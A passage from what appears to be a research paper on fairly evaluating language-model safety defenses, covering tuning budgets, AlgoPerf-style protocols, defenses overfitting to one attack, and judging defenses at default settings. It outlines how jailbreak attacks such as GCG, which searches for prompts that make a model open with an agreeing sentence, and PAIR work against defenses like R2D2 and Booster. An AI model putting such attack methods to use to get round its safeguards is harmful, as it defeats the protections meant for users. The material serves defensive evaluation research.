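Well-funded groups would keep an advantage under any of these protocols. If one group gives every method in its paper 300 trials and another gives every method 30, the comparisons within each paper are fair, but the first group's defense will look better when readers compare the two papers. Reporting expected results at a common budget fixes most of this, but it can't correct for work done before the official search begins. An AlgoPerf entrant could run thousands of private trials to find a good search space, and the organizers would count only the five trials they drew from it. Testing on new tasks limits how much that private work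 helps, but a group that has tried its method on many tasks will still know more about which settings work.

### Overfitting to the tuning attack

A defense tuned on one attack may work mainly against that attack. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defense that trains a model to resist GCG. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a particular sentence agreeing to the request. R2D2 also works fairly well against other attacks that aim for such sentences, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on them. The held-out attack should therefore work differently from the tuning attack, because a second attack that aimed for the same sentence would have made R2D2 look more general than it is.

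AlgoPerf's organizers had a similar worry and included hidden variants of some tasks. Leaving the variants out would have changed the external ranking very little, and they now recommend dropping them to save money. That recommendation doesn't carry over well to safety evaluations, because the hidden tasks were small variations on the public ones, such as a different activation function, whereas an attacker can look for whatever the defense handles worst. A held-out attack also loses its value once it is well known, because the next group can tune its defense against it.

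### The case for judging a method at its defaults

Many people who adopt a defense will never tune it, perhaps because they lack the compute or have no one who can run realistic attacks. For them, the most useful result is how well the defense works at its published settings. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues make this argument for optimizers, since a hyperparameter search often takes too much compute for a large training run. Evaluating at default settings also rewards inventors for making their methods easy to use.

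But a default that works on one model may fail on another. Booster, for example, protected Qwen3-8B well against the weakened attack only after tuning. A default-only comparison would be useful to someone who plans to use Booster without tuning it, but it would understate what the method can do. Because the worked protocol includes each defense's published setting among its trials, the group could report both results. To make them comparable for the tuning attack, it would need to run another 40-trial search with that attack on each default version, for a total of 120 more attack runs.

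The case for defaults doesn't extend to the attack, since an attacker who fails at the default learning rate can simply try another.
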